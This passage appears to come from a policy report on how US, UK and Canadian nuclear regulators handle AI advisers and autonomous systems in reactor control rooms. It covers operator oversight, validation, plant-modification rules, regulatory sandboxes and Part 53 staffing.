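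Research with Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator from Idaho National Laboratory, supports this. In one experiment, 16 nuclear engineering students in South Korea completed four rounds of four scenarios each. Their situation awareness, speed and accuracy differed significantly between rounds, and their accuracy became similar to that of working operators. Students are therefore reasonable substitutes for operators in studies of routine tasks. They are much less likely to show how operators would catch an AI system's mistake in an unfamiliar accident, which takes a deeper understanding of the plant.

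Halden researchers have run experiments with licensed operators. One, by Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau (2010) and summarised by Watkins and colleagues, compared an ordinary interface with one that showed operators more about what the automation was doing. The more transparent interface improved situation awareness and increased trust, but it did not improve overall performance. Operators became worse at detecting disturbances in the plant, possibly because they had too much to watch.

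This is probably the most useful of these results for AI advice, although the experiment did not involve AI. An AI adviser that explains every recommendation at length could distract operators from the plant, and they might trust it more without getting better at noticing when it is wrong.

### Handing control back and forth

In their 2024 paper, CNSC, ONR and NRC ask designers to decide, before people and AI share a task, how the operator or the AI system will recognise that a person needs to intervene and how control will pass between them. They also ask designers to decide when and how the AI system may get control back once the operator has taken over. The regulators do not prescribe how to do this, but they suggest that training should cover how to spot an AI failure, take over and restore the system afterwards.

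Suppose a leaking relief valve is slowly lowering the pressure in a reactor's coolant system, and in ten minutes the protection system will trip the reactor. The crew could isolate the leaking valve by closing another valve upstream of it. But the AI adviser wrongly reports that a spray valve, which lowers the pressure when it opens, has stuck partly open, and it recommends shutting off the spray.

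The times here are illustrative. The operator needs one minute to read the advice and two to check it, and either remedy takes three minutes to carry out. Diagnosing the fault without help takes six minutes.

| What the crew does | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Checks the advice, finds it correct and follows it | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 minutes |
| Checks the advice, rejects it and then starts its own diagnosis | 1 + 2 + 6 + 3 = 12 minutes |
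| Has a second operator diagnose the fault from the beginning | 6 + 3 = 9 minutes |

The operator has time to accept the advice but not to reject it and find the right answer. In this example, oversight works only if someone begins an independent diagnosis before anyone knows that the adviser is wrong. That person should preferably not see the recommendation first, because it could influence what they look for. If the licensee had used the adviser to justify a smaller crew, there might be nobody available to do this.

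The AI system might detect that its diagnosis does not fit all the readings, but a system that assigns high confidence to a wrong diagnosis may well give no warning. The operator then needs a specific check, which would be much more useful than an instruction to "verify the diagnosis". For example, a leaking relief valve heats the pipe downstream of it, so the screen could show that pipe's temperature next to the recommendation.

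The AI system in this example only gives advice, so the operator already has the controls and can decline to follow it. Handing over control would be harder if the AI system had been operating the valves itself. Park and colleagues point out that when automation fails, operators have to understand what it has done, then correct the problem manually. An operator with ten minutes to act could find a clear record of the AI system's recent actions more useful than a detailed explanation of its reasoning.

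If an AI adviser misses a leak, a cautious rule would keep it switched off for the rest of the event and let the shift supervisor restore it only after engineers had found out why it failed. The adviser's output may look sensible again once the crew has isolated the leak and the pressure recovers, but that does not explain the failure.

If the crew runs out of time, the protection system still trips the reactor. This backup is essential because a British or Canadian safety case would not normally rely on an operator who had only ten minutes to act. The AI adviser could help the crew avoid a trip, but the plant must be safe without that help.

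### What validation can miss

If the adviser were right in a simulator test of this event, the test would measure only how quickly the crew follows good advice. The crew would finish in six minutes, and the applicant could claim a margin of four. NRC guidance on modifications recognises this kind of margin, in which people show that they can complete an action in less time than the analysis allows. But the same crew could need twelve minutes if the advice were wrong.

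Crews are unlikely to encounter wrong advice during validation unless testers insert it deliberately. If the AI adviser is wrong in one event out of 200 and the validation uses 20 random events, the probability that at least one of them includes a mistake is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. But testers can only insert mistakes they have thought of, and with a learned model the important mistakes may be ones nobody expected.

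Experience on the job won't make up for this. An operator who gets 40 recommendations a year from the same adviser would see a wrong one about once every five years, and in the meantime would keep learning that checking is a waste of effort.

The operator might even be right to think so. Suppose the crew's own diagnosis is wrong in one event out of 20, and its mistakes are independent of the adviser's. The adviser is then right and the crew wrong in about 5.0% of events, and the reverse is true in about 0.5%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the adviser about ten times out of eleven. A crew that always deferred to the adviser would make fewer mistakes than one that always trusted itself, but it would never catch the adviser's mistakes.

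This is a serious problem for human checks on highly capable AI. Telling operators to be more sceptical would mostly lead them to reject good advice. Giving them evidence that the AI system does not use, such as readings from a separate sensor, would help more, because a conflict with independent evidence is more informative than a difference of opinion. Procedures could also set out what the crew should do when they disagree with the system. If an action is safe under both diagnoses, such as tripping the reactor, the crew can take it without deciding which diagnosis is right.

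Bye's self-described "wild idea" for keeping operators active is to have a language model mix good and bad advice at random. This seems too dangerous in a working control room, since an operator might follow the bad advice before anyone revealed it. But licensees could use the method in a simulator to check whether crews were becoming complacent.

Updating the AI model changes part of what the applicant validated, even if the screens look the same, because validation tests the crew and the machine together. Suppose crews have learned that the adviser often misses leaking relief valves, so they always check for them. An update fixes this weakness but makes the adviser slightly worse at recognising failed sensors. Even if the new version is more accurate on average, the crew and the adviser together may perform worse than before, because the crew is still checking for the old mistake.

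The monitoring stage of the NRC's model should in principle catch this, because it calls for a programme to ensure that changes to the plant do not significantly reduce safety. But if the adviser is rarely wrong, control room records may take years to show a decline. A licensee would learn more by giving crews a new set of simulator tests that include wrong advice after every significant update.

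That would be expensive for a model that changed every few months. The licensee could keep the same version for longer, but it would then have to accept known errors that an update could fix. Or it could give operators a role that depends less on the details of the model. Morrow and Hughes Green note that expecting people to intervene in a highly autonomous system creates very different challenges from limiting them to a basic manual shutdown. An operator who only has to recognise that the plant is outside its limits and shut it down needs to know much less about how the AI system behaves, but can correct far fewer of its mistakes.

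## Adding an AI system to an existing plant

Most reactors in these three countries are decades old, so licensees will usually add AI systems by modifying existing plants. The licensee must decide whether it can make the change on its own authority or must go to the regulator first. If it can proceed alone, it checks the AI system itself, and an inspector may review the system later.

In 2024, CNSC, ONR and NRC used a control-room AI adviser as an example. Suppose it reads several hundred plant signals, identifies the most likely fault and recommends a response. It is not connected to the controls, and the existing alarms, instruments and procedures stay in place. The regulators did not explain whether anyone outside the company would have to review the adviser before the crew started using it. That depends on each country's rules for changing a plant.

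### The American test

Licensees make too many changes to their plants for the NRC to approve each one. Section 50.59 of the regulations, which the agency rewrote in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (NRC, 1999), lets a licensee change its plant and procedures without a licence amendment if the change passes a test. The test compares the change with the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and how it would cope with accidents.

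The licensee first checks applicability, meaning whether section 50.59 is the right rule for the change. Some subjects, including security plans, emergency plans and maintenance, have their own more specific rules. If the change requires new technical specifications, the licensee must apply for an amendment regardless of the later steps.

The licensee next screens the change. *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the Code of Federal Regulations, as of July 2026, defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that "affects a design function", meaning a job that the safety analysis relies on. *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (NRC, 2000) accepted a Nuclear Energy Institute method that counts only adverse effects. A change with no adverse effects "screens out", and the licensee can go ahead.

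A change that does not screen out needs a written evaluation against eight criteria. Meeting any one of them means that the licensee must apply for an amendment:

| The licensee needs an amendment if the change would | How the adviser might do this |
|---|---|
| Make a known accident more than minimally more frequent | Bad advice leads crews to upset the water supply to the steam generators |
| Make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely | Crews run a pump outside its normal range |
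| Make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse | Crews isolate a leak later than the analysis assumes |
| Make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse | Crews are slow to start a standby pump because the adviser missed the failure |
| Create the possibility of a new type of accident | Crews put valves in a combination that nobody analysed |
| Create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result | One wrong diagnosis leads crews to switch off two cooling systems |
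| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against release | The licensee runs the fuel hotter because the adviser gives earlier warnings |
| Depart from an approved method of analysis | A learned model replaces the program that calculates fuel temperature |

The licensee would probably try to screen the adviser out. It could argue that the adviser controls nothing, that operators still follow approved procedures, and that the safety analysis does not rely on it. This is reasonable, but for slower accidents the safety analysis does rely on operators, and section 50.59 covers the actions and response times that the analysis assumes. If the adviser could slow the crew down or send it to the wrong valve, the effect on a design function is arguably adverse, even though the adviser is not connected to the equipment that performs that function.

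If the adviser does need an evaluation, the licensee has to show that any increase in accidents and malfunctions is minimal, which is hard without a failure probability. For digital equipment, the NRC lets licensees base their case instead on design features, the quality of development and operating experience. A licensee would have little operating experience to cite for a new learned model.

Licensees can make many changes without prior NRC review. If a change passes the evaluation, the licensee keeps the record and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. If the change screens out before evaluation, the NRC receives no summary, but inspectors can ask for the paperwork. The NRC's instructions to inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (NRC, 2001), therefore cover both which changes need a recorded evaluation and which need approval. The licensee would still be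 responsible for a screening drafted by a language model.

Maintenance is probably the largest gap in the rules for AI. The turbine-maintenance tool described earlier would most likely be excluded from section 50.59 at the first step because a separate rule covers maintenance. That rule requires the licensee to monitor equipment performance, so the NRC might first learn about the tool from any extra reactor trips it caused.

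Part 53 plants will have a separate route for changing programmes in their licensing basis. *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a licensee to change the plant, procedures or organisation described in a programme document without prior approval if the change needs no new technical specification or exemption and conforms to the requirements for that programme. These conditions are the same whether a person or an AI system does the work.

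### The British and Canadian tests

In Britain, Licence Condition 22 covers any modification to existing plant or processes that may affect safety. The licensee must have arrangements for controlling modifications and for classifying each one by its safety significance. Licensees usually do this by considering what could happen if the modification were designed or carried out badly.

The British approach suits AI better than the American criteria do, because a licensee that cannot say how often an AI adviser will be wrong can still work out what would happen if it were wrong and the crew believed it. If the protection system would still shut down and cool the reactor, the adviser might fall into a middle category. The licensee's own independent assessors would then review the safety case, and ONR might never formally rule on it.

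The licensee's own arrangements normally require ONR's agreement, a formal permission, before a modification in the highest category proceeds. ONR can also divide the work into stages that need its consent, call in a modification from a lower category, or order the licensee to halt. A British licensee therefore has considerable freedom in classifying the adviser, but ONR can override that classification without showing that a particular criterion has been met.

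In Canada, a change that would take a plant outside its licensing basis needs the Commission's approval first. A change is more likely to need approval if it would reduce safety margins, add a new kind of hazard or weaken defence in depth. The licensee must also give written notice of changes to the plant or its operation that depart from the design, programmes or methods in the licensing basis. The notice must come before the change for some documents and can come at the same time for others. Each power reactor licence comes with a licence conditions handbook, in which CNSC staff explain how they will check compliance.

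A Canadian licensee could probably install the adviser after notifying the CNSC, as long as the operators' documented duties stayed the same. If the licensee rewrote its emergency procedures around the adviser, the CNSC would have much more reason to treat the change as a departure from what the Commission had licensed.

### Changing one fact at a time

None of these procedures has a threshold for AI or for autonomy. Small changes to the adviser still move it across the thresholds they do have. The table gives the likeliest outcomes, since none of the regulators appears to have published a decision on a system like this:

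| What the AI system does | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches documents | Screens out | Lowest category, if any | Licensee decides |
| Ranks alarms on an extra screen | Probably screens out | Low or middle category | Licensee decides, perhaps with notice |
| Ranks alarms and hides some | Evaluation | Middle category or higher | Notice, or approval if margins shrink |
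| Recommends actions | Open to dispute at screening | Middle category or higher | Notice likely |
| Closes one valve by itself | Evaluation, perhaps no amendment | Depends on the valve | Notice or approval |
| Closes valves in several cooling systems | Amendment likely | Highest category, with ONR's agreement | Approval likely |

The search tool is mostly harmless if it opens the approved procedure at the right page. If it summarises the procedure instead, it could turn "close the valve if pressure is below the limit" into "close the valve", and the crew would then be following an instruction that nobody had approved. The licensee might still call this a search tool, although it has in effect changed a procedure.

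For alarms, the threshold depends on time. Suppose clean water is slowly diluting the neutron-absorbing boron in a reactor's coolant. Under the safety analysis, the crew has 15 minutes from the alarm to stop the flow, and finding and stopping it takes eight. If the AI system ranks the alarm tenth and the crew notices it five minutes late, the crew finishes after 13 minutes, with a margin of two minutes instead of seven. If the alarm is hidden for eight minutes, the crew finishes after 16 minutes, which is too late. Even though the AI system only rearranged a list, the licensee can no longer claim that a design function is unaffected.

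The version that acts by itself needs an evaluation, because the Nuclear Energy Institute's method treats replacing a manual action with an automatic one as adverse. But if the AI system can close only one valve, the safety analysis may already cover that valve closing by mistake. The malfunction would then have no new result, and the licensee might avoid an amendment if it could also satisfy the criteria on likelihood. If the same AI system operated valves in several cooling systems, one error could disable all of those systems at once, which the analysis probably doesn't cover.

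An AI system with limited control over one valve could therefore pass review more easily than an AI adviser whose recommendations cover the whole plant. This makes some sense, because engineers can calculate what a valve will do but not what a crew will believe. If an AI system changed reactor power, the rules on licensed operators would also apply. A licensee that wanted a smaller crew because of the adviser would have to justify that separately under the staffing rules.

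### When the model changes

Retraining a model is a bigger change than replacing a worn pump with an identical one, because the retrained model is in effect a new one, even if the display and the supplier stay the same. An update that could affect safety therefore needs its own screening or classification.

AI systems may also need frequent updates. CNSC, ONR and NRC expect them to need more corrective maintenance than conventional software because of data drift, in which the plant's data stops resembling the training data, and model drift, in which the model no longer represents the plant properly. They warn that retraining can introduce new biases. A licensee may have to choose between keeping a model that is slowly getting worse and replacing it with one that has little evidence to support it.

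Small updates can also add up to a large increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. When a licensee can calculate that likelihood, the Nuclear Energy Institute's method uses a doubling as the threshold. Suppose each of four updates makes a malfunction 1.5 times as likely, and the licensee compares each version only with the one before. Each update stays below the threshold, but together they make a malfunction about five times as likely. The licensee can avoid this by comparing each new version with the one it originally justified.

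A model that keeps learning in service changes without anyone deciding to change it, so the licensee has no separate updates to compare and cannot classify the modification beforehand. In the 2023 British trial, described in ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, participants recommended locking the algorithm and controlling modifications to it. They thought self-learning systems might challenge the current guidance on modifications (Condition 22) and operating instructions (Condition 24).

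The plant can also change while the model stays locked. The trial's examples include ageing motors and changes in lighting or temperature. Suppose a technician replaces a pressure sensor with an approved equivalent that produces slightly more electrical noise. The change passes review because the new sensor still does its job, but the model was not trained on data with that noise and starts to misdiagnose leaks. To catch this, the licensee would need to list every sensor the model uses and retest the model whenever one changed.

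ONR (2026) wants supplier contracts to provide for secure and traceable updates, and notes that suppliers may resist handing over evidence because they want to protect their intellectual property. If a supplier hosted the model and updated it remotely, the plant could be using a new version before the licensee had classified the change.

ONR does not think every change needs complete revalidation, and it suggests a framework for judging the impact of each one. For the adviser, the licensee could treat an update as minor if it used the same signals, offered the same kinds of advice, and responded correctly to a fixed set of simulated faults, including every fault an earlier version had got wrong. An update that added a new kind of advice would need complete revalidation.

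### Trials with mock safety cases

Regulators have tested some of these arguments with industry in sandboxes, before anyone applies for permission. The participants write parts of a mock safety case and look for places where the argument fails. In the British trials, the case had to show that the AI system's requirements were well defined, that the system met them at first, and that it would continue to do so. To support the last claim, the safety case has to cover change control from the start.

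ONR and the Environment Agency describe their 2023 pilot as the world's first regulatory sandbox in the nuclear industry. One of its two applications was an AI system for deciding where to inspect a plant's structures for defects. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, had about a 90% probability of detecting the defects. The AI would recommend things to inspect if used as an "advisor", but as a "supervisor" it could also decide that something did not need inspecting, so nobody would look at it.

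The other application was a robot that handled highly radioactive material in a glove box. In one version, a person steered the arms and the AI gave physical feedback through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the AI did the job while a person supervised remotely. For the autonomous version, the participants' main engineering change would be to replace the glove box with a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault.

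The participants could not put a reliability figure on either AI component. They concluded that where a failure could have significant consequences, the user should assume that the AI will fail (a failure probability of 1). For the control-room adviser, the licensee would assume that the recommendation is wrong and show that the reactor stays safe anyway. This standard is demanding, but it lets a licensee write a safety case without a reliability figure for the AI.

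The pilot also recommended introducing AI in phases, beginning with uses that have no safety significance. It warned against assuming that a model's old training data is good enough for a new job. For the adviser, this implies fairly clearly that a model that had performed well at one reactor for five years would still be treated as a new system at another.

**The 2025–26 project.** ONR led a seven-month project, from September 2025 to March 2026, on AI that interprets images and sorts what it finds. The models learned from labelled examples and stayed fixed afterwards. The applications came from four companies, including the builder of the Hinkley Point C power station and the operator of the Sellafield nuclear site:

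- **Weld inspection.** One AI component sorts X-ray images of welds into "cleared" and "with defects", and another decides which defects need action. A qualified radiographer reviews those defects but only samples the cleared images.
- **Waste sludge.** An AI component watches video of falling sludge, estimates how runny it is, and advises an operator how far to fill a storage container.
- **Waste sorting.** An AI component picks out particular items by sight, and a conventional gamma detector then checks their radioactivity.

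The weld system had to detect 90% of the defects that need action, at 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. Under the formula for failure-free tests, 29 detections in a row would be enough, while a reactor trip system would need tens of thousands of successful tests. This largely explains why narrow inspection tools are easier to justify. However, good manufacturing leaves few real defects to test on, so developers may need artificial ones. The training and test sets also contained no images of normal welds, so the tests could not measure how often the system would raise false alarms on sound welds.

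A radiographer who checked one in ten cleared images at random would see few of the defective welds that the system had cleared. If 100 welds had defects that needed action, a system that just met the target would clear ten of them, and the radiographer would see about one of those ten. The safety case would have to rely on other protection for the remaining nine, such as pressure tests or leak detection.

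In waste sorting, the AI fell further short of the company's goal. The manual process had sent no items to the wrong place, and the company wanted to keep that record while working faster. The AI component was detecting about 80% of the items. The gamma detector can correct some mistakes, but if it checks only the items the AI picks out, it cannot find the ones the AI missed.

ONR found no fundamental reason why these ideas would be incompatible with British regulation. This finding is tentative, because the project relied on limited information and a separate team would assess any real application. The project supports the view that AI could be used under British rules, but it does not show that any of these systems is safe enough to use. ONR plans to review progress with the companies in early 2027.

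The British pilot led to an international version called RegLab, run by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). RegLab lasts until September 2027 (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*), and the CNSC, ONR and NRC all support it. About 30 people met in Toronto in October 2025 for the main workshop of its first exercise (OECD NEA, *AI in nuclear operations*).

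The exercise concerned AI that monitors a plant in real time for anomalies. Participants thought it could give earlier warnings and reduce costs, but they had trouble with explanations and data. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that explainability alone is not enough where a failure could seriously affect safety. They still wanted defence in depth, data that represents the plant well, and reasons that an auditor can check.

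Participants also considered using the AI system to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. The monitoring tool would then become part of the safety argument, since the smaller margin is acceptable only if the warnings are right. Nuclear News reports that participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for this use. One option was to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. They also saw that giving regulators live plant data could shift legal responsibility, because a regulator that could see the same warning as the crew might have to explain why it did not act.

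RegLab then considered AI agents that plan maintenance, both supervised and fully autonomous. OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) describes the May 2026 meeting in South Korea, whose findings were still to come. The subject is useful because maintenance is where an American licensee is most likely to be able to introduce AI without prior review.

### Tools classed as advisory

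All three procedures are less strict for an AI tool if a person makes the final decision. The licensee can then say that the tool performs no safety function and so does not need the evidence required for safety software. But a tool can determine what happens even if it has no formal authority.

The sludge system's output is advisory, and a qualified person decides how far to fill the container. But if that person has no other measurement of the sludge, they are mostly accepting the AI's number. The inspection system in the 2023 pilot also influences decisions when it recommends where to look, because inspectors with limited time will probably leave the other places for later.

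Participants in that pilot wanted users to begin with a "spirit of distrust" and challenge the AI. They also accepted that operators might eventually have to justify overruling it. That would discourage operators from overruling the AI, and the change paperwork would not record this pressure.

There is a fair argument against strict rules for advisory tools. After Three Mile Island, the NRC introduced a safety-parameter display but did not require it to meet the standards for safety equipment. A stricter rule might have delayed a useful aid for years. Strict rules for AI could likewise keep good advice from crews because nobody could prove how often the AI was wrong.

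The NRC, however, required that operators be trained to respond to accidents both with and without that display. The display also showed measurements that operators could compare with other instruments, whereas an AI adviser shows a conclusion. The precedent therefore supports a lighter standard for AI advisers only if crews can respond to accidents without them.

Before claiming that a tool is advisory, a licensee could test in a simulator how much crews depend on it. The licensee could switch the tool off without warning and see whether crews still met the response times in the safety analysis. It could also have the tool give deliberately wrong advice. If crews followed that advice in six runs out of 20, the licensee would have to assume that crews would act on about 30% of the tool's serious mistakes, and classify the tool accordingly.

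One test at installation would not be enough. Suppose the adviser screens out in its first year because the crew does not depend on it. In the third year, the licensee shortens the training in manual diagnosis because crews rarely need it. In the fifth, the licensee removes an old alarm panel that nobody looks at. Each change seems minor compared with the plant at the time, and neither of the later ones involves AI. By the end, the crew cannot manage without the adviser, but in the only safety paperwork on the adviser, the crew is still recorded as not depending on it.

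A more capable adviser would make these later changes more tempting because the licensee would have better reasons for each one. The licensee should therefore be required to keep true the original claim that nobody depends on the adviser, and to test this regularly in a simulator with the adviser turned off or giving wrong advice. If crews start to fail these tests, the licensee should either restore their ability to work without the adviser or justify the adviser as equipment that safety depends on.

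## Reactors designed to run with fewer, remote or no operators

The rules for existing plants are based on the assumption that safety depends partly on the crew. Developers of many small reactors say the safety of their designs will not depend on operators, because physical processes will cool the fuel and slow the chain reaction even if no one acts. If they are right, operators matter less, and the minimum crew required in the United States makes little sense for a reactor that fits in a shipping container.

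The argument starts with decay heat, the heat that fuel keeps giving off after shutdown. A few hours after shutdown, it is still roughly 1% of the reactor's full thermal power. That is 30 megawatts at a large plant of 3,000 thermal megawatts, where pumps must carry the heat away for days, but only 100 kilowatts at a microreactor of 10 thermal megawatts, where it may escape through the vessel wall without a pump. In many microreactor designs, the chain reaction also weakens as the fuel heats up. So a power cut that would start an emergency at a large plant might need no response at a microreactor.

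*Part 53*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, describes a "structural mismatch" between the older rules and such designs, which developers can fix only through exemptions or reinterpretation. The NRC's Part 53 rule, intended to remove this mismatch, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* (2026).

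### The tests for a self-reliant plant

The text in eCFR's *Part 53* (2026), the online edition of the federal regulations, divides plants into two classes. A self-reliant-mitigation facility can deal with accidents without help from its operators. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", and its operators need individual licences much like those at existing reactors. The NRC decides which class a plant belongs to when it approves the operating licence. To count as self-reliant, a design must pass five tests:

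- The plant meets Part 53's safety criteria without relying on people to mitigate an accident.
- The risk assessment shows acceptable results for the analysed events, again without human action.
- The analysis of what the plant must do to stay safe, and of who or what does it, gives no required safety function to a person.
- The plant's response relies only on features that credible human errors cannot disable and that need no manual operation when equipment fails.
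- The safety analysis finds no important human action that defence in depth requires.

A design fails these tests if someone has to open a valve within three days, even though that is plenty of time to do it. It also fails if an operator could credibly mistakenly switch off the cooling it depends on.

A plant can pass these tests without relying on physics alone, because Part 53 lets a designer assign safety functions to automation and to active equipment such as pumps, as well as to passive features. A plant where a computer detects overheating and starts a pump could therefore qualify, as long as no person has to help and no credible human error can stop the system from working. A plant where an AI system decides to start the pump could also qualify, although the licensee would still have to prove that the software works. The class name therefore does not show whether a plant relies on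 physics or software to stay safe without people.

The distinction matters because engineers can get much stronger evidence of how quickly a reactor vessel loses heat, by heating a test vessel and measuring it, than of how often a learned controller fails.

### Operators under a general licence

A self-reliant plant has generally licensed reactor operators (GLROs). The regulation grants this licence, without an application, to any individual whose job at the plant may involve manipulating the controls and who observes certain restrictions, including limits on alcohol and drugs. An AI system cannot hold this licence or the older operator licences.

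| | Individually licensed operator under Part 53 | GLRO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the licence | The NRC, after an application and an examination | The regulation, for anyone in a qualifying job |
| Initial examination | The NRC approves each one | The licensee runs it under a programme the NRC has approved |
| Repeat examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval set in the programme |
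| Medical examination | Every two years | None specified, although fitness-for-duty rules apply |
| End of the licence | After six years, or when the job ends | When the job ends |

The licensee trains GLROs, examines them and keeps them proficient. It may waive the examination if its approved programme allows this. The NRC can still attend examinations, inspect the records and suspend an individual GLRO's licence, and it receives a list of GLROs' names once a year.

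The records matter more here than at a conventional plant because the NRC does not approve each operator individually. The agency refused the Nuclear Energy Institute's request to drop the requirement to keep examination answers because it needs them for audits and inspections (NRC, 2026).

In its replies to comments, the NRC treats a GLRO as equivalent to a senior operator, because a GLRO can direct other operators. One GLRO could therefore be the whole operating crew. A GLRO must be able to interpret plant data, judge whether equipment is fit for service, shut down the reactor, send out maintenance staff and notify the authorities in an emergency. The job is more like a duty manager's than a traditional reactor operator's, and moving control rods is a small part of it.

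### What replaces the fixed crew

Part 53 has no table of minimum crews. Each applicant writes a staffing plan, which the NRC approves with the licence.

An interaction-dependent plant needs human factors analysis to justify the number and qualifications of its operators. A self-reliant plant needs enough GLROs to "continually monitor" its fuelled reactors and to keep someone responsible for the facility at all times. Both also need an explanation of how the people on shift can reach someone with an engineering degree or professional licence in situations that their procedures and training do not cover. The 2024 proposal would also have required numbers for support staff, such as maintenance workers, but the NRC removed this after the Nuclear Energy Institute objected.

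Licensees can make some changes to the approved plan without prior NRC approval, under the same rule that covers other programme documents. A licensee that started with three GLROs on each shift and then installed an AI monitoring system might conclude that one was enough. That GLRO would still formally be monitoring the plant "continually", but mostly by waiting for the AI system to report a problem.

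**Remote operation.** None of these staffing provisions requires a GLRO to be at the reactor. The design must let operators start a shutdown immediately "from their location". At a self-reliant plant, it must also give GLROs the data to evaluate an emergency and let them promptly dispatch staff and immediately carry out their part of the emergency plan. A control centre in another state could apparently meet these requirements with a good enough connection.

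If the connection failed, a remote operator could no longer shut down the reactor. A cautious design would therefore shut the reactor down automatically if it lost contact for more than, say, a minute. That is easy to accept at a factory with grid power. In an Arctic town that depends on the reactor for heat, a shutdown caused by a satellite fault in January could be more dangerous than letting the reactor run, so the licensee would have to show that the town had backup heat.

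Part 53 also sets no limit on how many reactors one GLRO may monitor. If one person monitors 20 identical microreactors, and each needs half an hour of attention every ten days, the work averages one hour a day. But if all 20 use the same AI controller and a faulty update affects them together, the operator has ten hours of work at once. A staffing plan based on the average day would not cover this, so the NRC would need to consider what could affect the whole fleet at the same time.

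The remaining human duties at a self-reliant plant are as follows:

| Task | What Part 53 requires of people |
|---|---|
| Mitigating an accident | Nothing that the safety analysis relies on |
| Monitoring the reactor | Enough GLROs to monitor continually |
| Manipulating the controls | Normally only a GLRO may do it |
| Shutting down | A GLRO must be able to start it immediately, even if automation can too |
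| Following grid demand | An automatic system may refuse unsafe requests instead of a GLRO |
| Loading fuel | A GLRO must be present, supervising directly, with no other duties |
| Departing from the licence in an emergency | A GLRO or senior operator must approve first |

The clearest requirement for someone to be physically present is during fuel loading, although it does not apply to a design that refuels while running at power. A licensee needs emergency procedures only if people have a role in responding to accidents, so a self-reliant plant might have none. An operator who faced an accident that the analysis did not cover would then have authority to act but no written procedure to follow.

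### Why the NRC kept any human requirements

The proposed Part 53 drew 152 submissions. Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies, a small company, wrote that the section on the role of personnel had no clear criteria for success and would cover the entire plant. He called this "astoundingly excessive" and later proposed deleting the section.

His complaint has some merit. A developer who has designed a reactor to need no operators must still analyse every safety function, describe how the plant will be run and submit a staffing plan. Part 50 has no direct equivalent of some of these requirements.

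The NRC replied that they were unnecessary under Part 50 only because that rule was written for one way of running a plant and set the crew to match. If each applicant proposes its own arrangement, the agency needs to know what the staff will do before it can judge whether there are enough of them. For example, some developers plan to combine the operator's job with other work on site. Such an operator might be out in the plant when an alarm sounds in the control room, and a reviewer who looked only at the alarm screen would miss the problem.

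The agency also expects the burden to shrink as the human role does, and it anticipates little additional human factors review for self-reliant designs. That seems sensible for a plant that depends on passive cooling. It is less convincing for a plant that has replaced operators with complex software, because supervising the software would raise harder questions while the review became lighter.

### Executive Order 14300 and the rules still to come

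Work on Part 53 began before the current push for speed. Congress required a new licensing framework in a 2019 law, and according to the NRC's *Part 53* page, the ADVANCE Act of 2024 reinforced the need for it. The NRC had proposed GLROs by October 2024.

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directs the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. It also calls for high-volume licensing of microreactors and a faster route for designs that other federal departments have tested. These instructions don't concern operators directly, but a company that wants to sell hundreds of small reactors can hardly afford a full crew for each, so the order increases the pressure to run them remotely.

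The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes Part 57 in response to the instruction on high-volume licensing. Part 57 would cover reactors from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, many of them factory-built. The NRC thinks it could issue an operating licence 6 to 12 months after accepting an application, if the application is complete and construction goes to plan. It considered using Part 53 instead, but that framework also has to cover large, complex reactors.

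Part 57 would have its own rules on operator licensing and human factors. In *NRC Part 57*, a blog post that supports the proposal, genathekernel says one licensed operator could theoretically run a whole fleet remotely, with nobody on site. This is a commentator's interpretation of a proposal, so it can't yet be treated as American law. The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for a final rule, but none seems to have appeared by then.

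In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broader overhaul of reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting. The proposal, which runs to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), also covers operator licensing. The public could comment until 31 August, and there is no sign yet of a final version. Until there is one, the existing Part 55 requirements still apply to operators at conventional plants.

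| Rule | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Part 53, with GLROs and staffing plans | In force since 29 April 2026 |
| Part 57 for microreactors | Proposed on 1 May 2026 |
| Overhaul of licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Reuse of Energy and Defense Department data | Final rule issued in late 2026, effective 30 days after publication |

### Reactors authorised outside the NRC

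Some new American reactors do not have an NRC licence. In August 2025 the Department of Energy chose 11 projects from ten companies for a pilot programme in which it authorises test reactors itself. Executive Order 14301 set a goal of three test reactors outside the national laboratories achieving a self-sustaining chain reaction by 4 July 2026. By late November, seven new microreactor designs had achieved one that year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). Five came through the department's pilot programmes and two were experiments at a federal research centre in Nevada.

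A private developer goes through five steps: a partnership agreement, an agreement on the safety design, a preliminary safety analysis, a final safety analysis and a readiness review. The GLRO rules do not apply because they cover only reactors under an NRC licence. The department's contractors have traditionally certified reactor operators under its orders, and its readiness reviews cover staff and procedures as well as equipment. Each pilot reactor's safety analysis and agreement with the department probably determine how many people it needs and whether they must be on site. This makes it harder for outsiders to compare the level of human control with what Part 53 requires.

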